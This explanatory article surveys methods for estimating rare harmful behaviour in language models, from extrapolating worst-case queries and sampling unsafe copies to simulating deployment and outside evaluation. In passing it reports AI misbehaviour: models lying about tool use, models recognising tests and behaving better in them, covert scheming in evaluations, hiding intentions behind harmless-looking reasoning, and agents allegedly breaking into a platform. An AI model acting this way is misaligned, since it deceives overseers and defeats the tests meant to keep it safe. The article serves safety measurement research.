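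If all 10,000 test conversations are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful behaviour, which is 3,000 times the true rate of one in ten million in this example. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take 30 million harmless conversations, and someone would have to check them all.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the observed rate of a very rare event is nearly always zero, whether its true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion. They studied a simplified version of the problem, estimating how often a particular word is the model's most likely next word when the input is random. Researchers have since tried to estimate the rates of harmful replies and to forecast what models will do in real conversations.

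### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply at least once if someone sends the same request 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the share of replies to it that show a given behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of queries, then forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

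They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each score against ln n, where 1 in n queries scores at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data. If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor.

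In an invented example, testers send 1,000 queries. About one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A tenfold increase in the number of queries, from 100 to 1,000, therefore reduces the number of zeros from six to four, which is two thirds of what it was. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will reduce it to two thirds again.

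| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest probability among the 1,000 queries were 1 in 30,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 310.

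Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses were for very small probabilities. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the highest ten.

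These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. The predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent.

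The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and both sets of queries came from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. A straight-line trend that holds from 1,000 to 100,000 queries may also stop holding before a billion.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The method needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its most likely reply to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, they got at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the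 requests.

To avoid drawing so many replies, they alter the model's internal activity so that it complies much more often, sample replies from this unsafe copy, and correct for the alteration. The technique is called importance sampling:

estimate = average of [p(reply) / q(reply)] over all sampled replies, counting harmless ones as 0

Here p is the probability that the original model would produce the reply, and q is the probability that the unsafe copy would. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies a fifth of the time, and is 2,000 times more likely than the original to produce each one. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful replies. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

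The estimate can be badly wrong if the copy fails in different ways from the original. If the original model can give a harmful answer in two ways, and the alteration makes only one of them common, a modest sample will probably miss the other. The estimate will then be too low, and no one will be able to tell from the sample.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained the copy instead and tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of repeated runs on one of their two models typically gave estimates within a factor of 16 of the true value. The researchers needed to know the true probabilities independently, so they used simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word. The larger model had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

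Both methods need access to the model's weights, which outsiders usually lack. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only sending prompts. They find the tenth of prompts that produce the most extreme replies, search near those for prompts that produce even more extreme replies, and repeat. If three such steps are followed by one in which 30 per cent of the replies are extreme enough to count as dangerous, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for wastefully long replies. But a program assembles the prompts from fragments of words, so they are unlike what people type. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

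Even an exact figure for one query is little help in predicting the figures for similar ones. Angell's team had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 5 with the worst rewording. The team then used a random 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were close, but the test was fairly easy because rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups.

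### Forecasts from past conversations

Developers can reuse real queries instead of inventing them. OpenAI researchers wrote about such "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, then compared predicted rates with those observed after release. They took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

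The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most informative, because they were fixed before the researchers looked at the results. The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
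| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Half the predictions for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate, far closer than most of the handbook's predictions for electronics. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and showed the rate falling, when it tripled.

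Across the three most recent releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation was about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. That assumption also had a median error of about 1.5, and the forecasts did not outperform it in the researchers' planned statistical test.

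The forecasts were more useful when rates changed. For categories of disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7. This is an advantage because someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know what will get worse, although 13 cases from one company are not many.

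Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as tools that did not work the same way. When they compared two simulations of GPT-5.4, one using old conversations and the other using new ones, the results differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering might therefore remove the worst errors. Accurate simulation will be harder for AI agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites. The team had one model imitate the tools' responses in coding work by OpenAI's staff. When that model had enough information about the original session, another model could not tell simulated sessions from real ones.

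The same grader counted cases before and after release, so a kind of deception that it cannot detect would be missing from both figures, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it dealt with fairly common behaviour. The researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

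Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. Based on these results, public data would help them find large problems, but they could predict which of two models would behave better only 64 per cent of the time.

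### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it can recognise tests and behaves better in them, the measured rate will be too low however large the test is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations that it takes to be real and in 0.01 per cent of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. Then

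rate in tests = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 5,000

rate in use = 0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 105

The test understates the rate by a factor of nearly 50. Running a million more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise.

The recognition rates in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. They showed it complete records and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 99 to 100 per cent of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The misbehaviour rates in the example are invented and can't be inferred from these results, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act differently if it does.

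GPT-5.2's written reasoning gives some idea of how often the model thinks about being tested unprompted. Its reasoning referred to being evaluated in 27 per cent of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of its own aims), compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It considered how it might be judged or supervised in 62 per cent of those tests and 76 per cent of tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI has also said that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

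An earlier experiment shows how this can make an improvement hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut the rate of covert actions in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent for the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that worked on the experiment, found that the same training raised the share of tests in which the models mentioned being evaluated, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini.

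For o3, stated awareness of being tested rose much less than covert actions fell, so it cannot account for all of the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Both organisations accept that test awareness may explain part of the result, though the experiment can't show how much.

Simulated conversations reduce this problem because they begin with real users' messages, but they help little with behaviour that real users almost never provoke, such as an attempt to escape supervision. Testers have to invent situations to provoke that behaviour, and invented situations are the ones GPT-5.2 recognised.

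### Multiplying estimates along a chain

The rate of harmful replies is only part of the risk, because most harmful replies lead to no serious harm. A quantitative risk model multiplies estimates for each step from an AI system's behaviour to its consequences, much as an analyst does along one path of a reactor's event tree. Few records exist for AI, so many of these estimates have to come from expert judgement.

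Take an invented model of major cyberattacks carried out with an AI system's help.

| Step | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the system | 100 a year |
| Its safeguards fail | 10% |
| The attacker then completes the attack | 5% |
| The attack causes major damage | 10% |

The product is 0.05 damaging attacks a year, or one every 20 years. Suppose the experts are 90 per cent sure that each of the four estimates is within a factor of five of the true value. If the errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the result extends a factor of 25 in each direction, from once in 500 years to more than once a year. If the same experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four estimates, the range would extend a factor of 625 in each direction, from once in 12,500 years to 31 times a year.

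The figure of once in 20 years is also misleading as an average. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the average is about 0.34 attacks a year, or one every three years, because underestimates raise the average more than overestimates lower it. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would need the average.

Only some of these steps are easy to check. Developers can test how often safeguards fail and use their logs to roughly estimate how many people try to misuse a system. The comparisons with ChatGPT conversations help check figures of this kind, but they provide no evidence about the last two steps. One could ask the same experts to forecast related outcomes that will be known within a year, such as the number of reported attacks of a certain type, and score their forecasts. That would test their judgement in general, though not on the worst attacks.

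A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It need not contain a probability. Apollo Research is now assessing four claims about OpenAI's models that could support a safety case, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. The claims are that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

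If each claim had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four would be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. But the last three are open to common-cause failure, as the reactor pumps were. A model that was good at hiding its intentions could behave well in tests, conceal its attempts and write harmless-looking reasoning. If there were a 5 per cent chance of that, the chance that all four claims were wrong would be about 1 in 200.

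### Publishing forecasts before release

Developers could build a record of how accurate their estimates are. Before each release, a company would publish the rates it expects for a list of behaviours, along with the exact definitions, the grader and the dates of the count. After release, it would count the same behaviours in the same way, and someone would score the forecasts. One release is not enough to judge accuracy, even with 20 categories, because a fault in the simulation can affect many categories at once.

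OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to this. On 6 March 2026, before the release, the researchers registered their predictions, hypotheses and scoring rule, and chose the second and third weeks after launch as the counting period. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors, one of which had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. They disclosed these changes and accept that the corrected comparison with OpenAI's usual test no longer counts as a confirmation.

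The choice of score also matters. Williams and colleagues used a score based on how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were right. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, yet it scores about 105 points worse per 100,000 replies than a perfect forecast. For calculator hacking, the gap is about 73 points, although that forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Common behaviours therefore dominate the total, which makes the score a poor fit for someone worried about rare disasters.

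*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that can weight rare events as heavily as common ones, or more heavily, and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. A forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. In the paper's comparison of methods on small models, the best one depended on the penalty, and a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised heavily.

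The rarest behaviours are hard to count even after release. A billion conversations would contain about 100 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and people will have to separate the real cases from these by reading the flagged conversations.

### What outside evaluators can see

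A company that makes the forecasts, grades the replies and counts the results is checking its own work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

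OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them unfinished models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which could help show whether those tests measure what they should. Apollo will place a team of six in the company for four months and publish two reports.

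Critics consider this much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen these arrangements.

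Lack of access to user data is the most important limit on outside checks of predicted rates. Anthropic does not share customer data even with METR, and the resources that OpenAI listed do not include users' conversations. Outsiders may be able to examine how a company makes its forecasts, but they could not check the observed rates against the original conversations. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a company could still let evaluators run an agreed grader on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

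Evaluators also need to know how much use produced the harmful cases. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, including one in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody can tell from that count alone whether the rate is closer to 80 in a thousand agent sessions or 80 in a billion.
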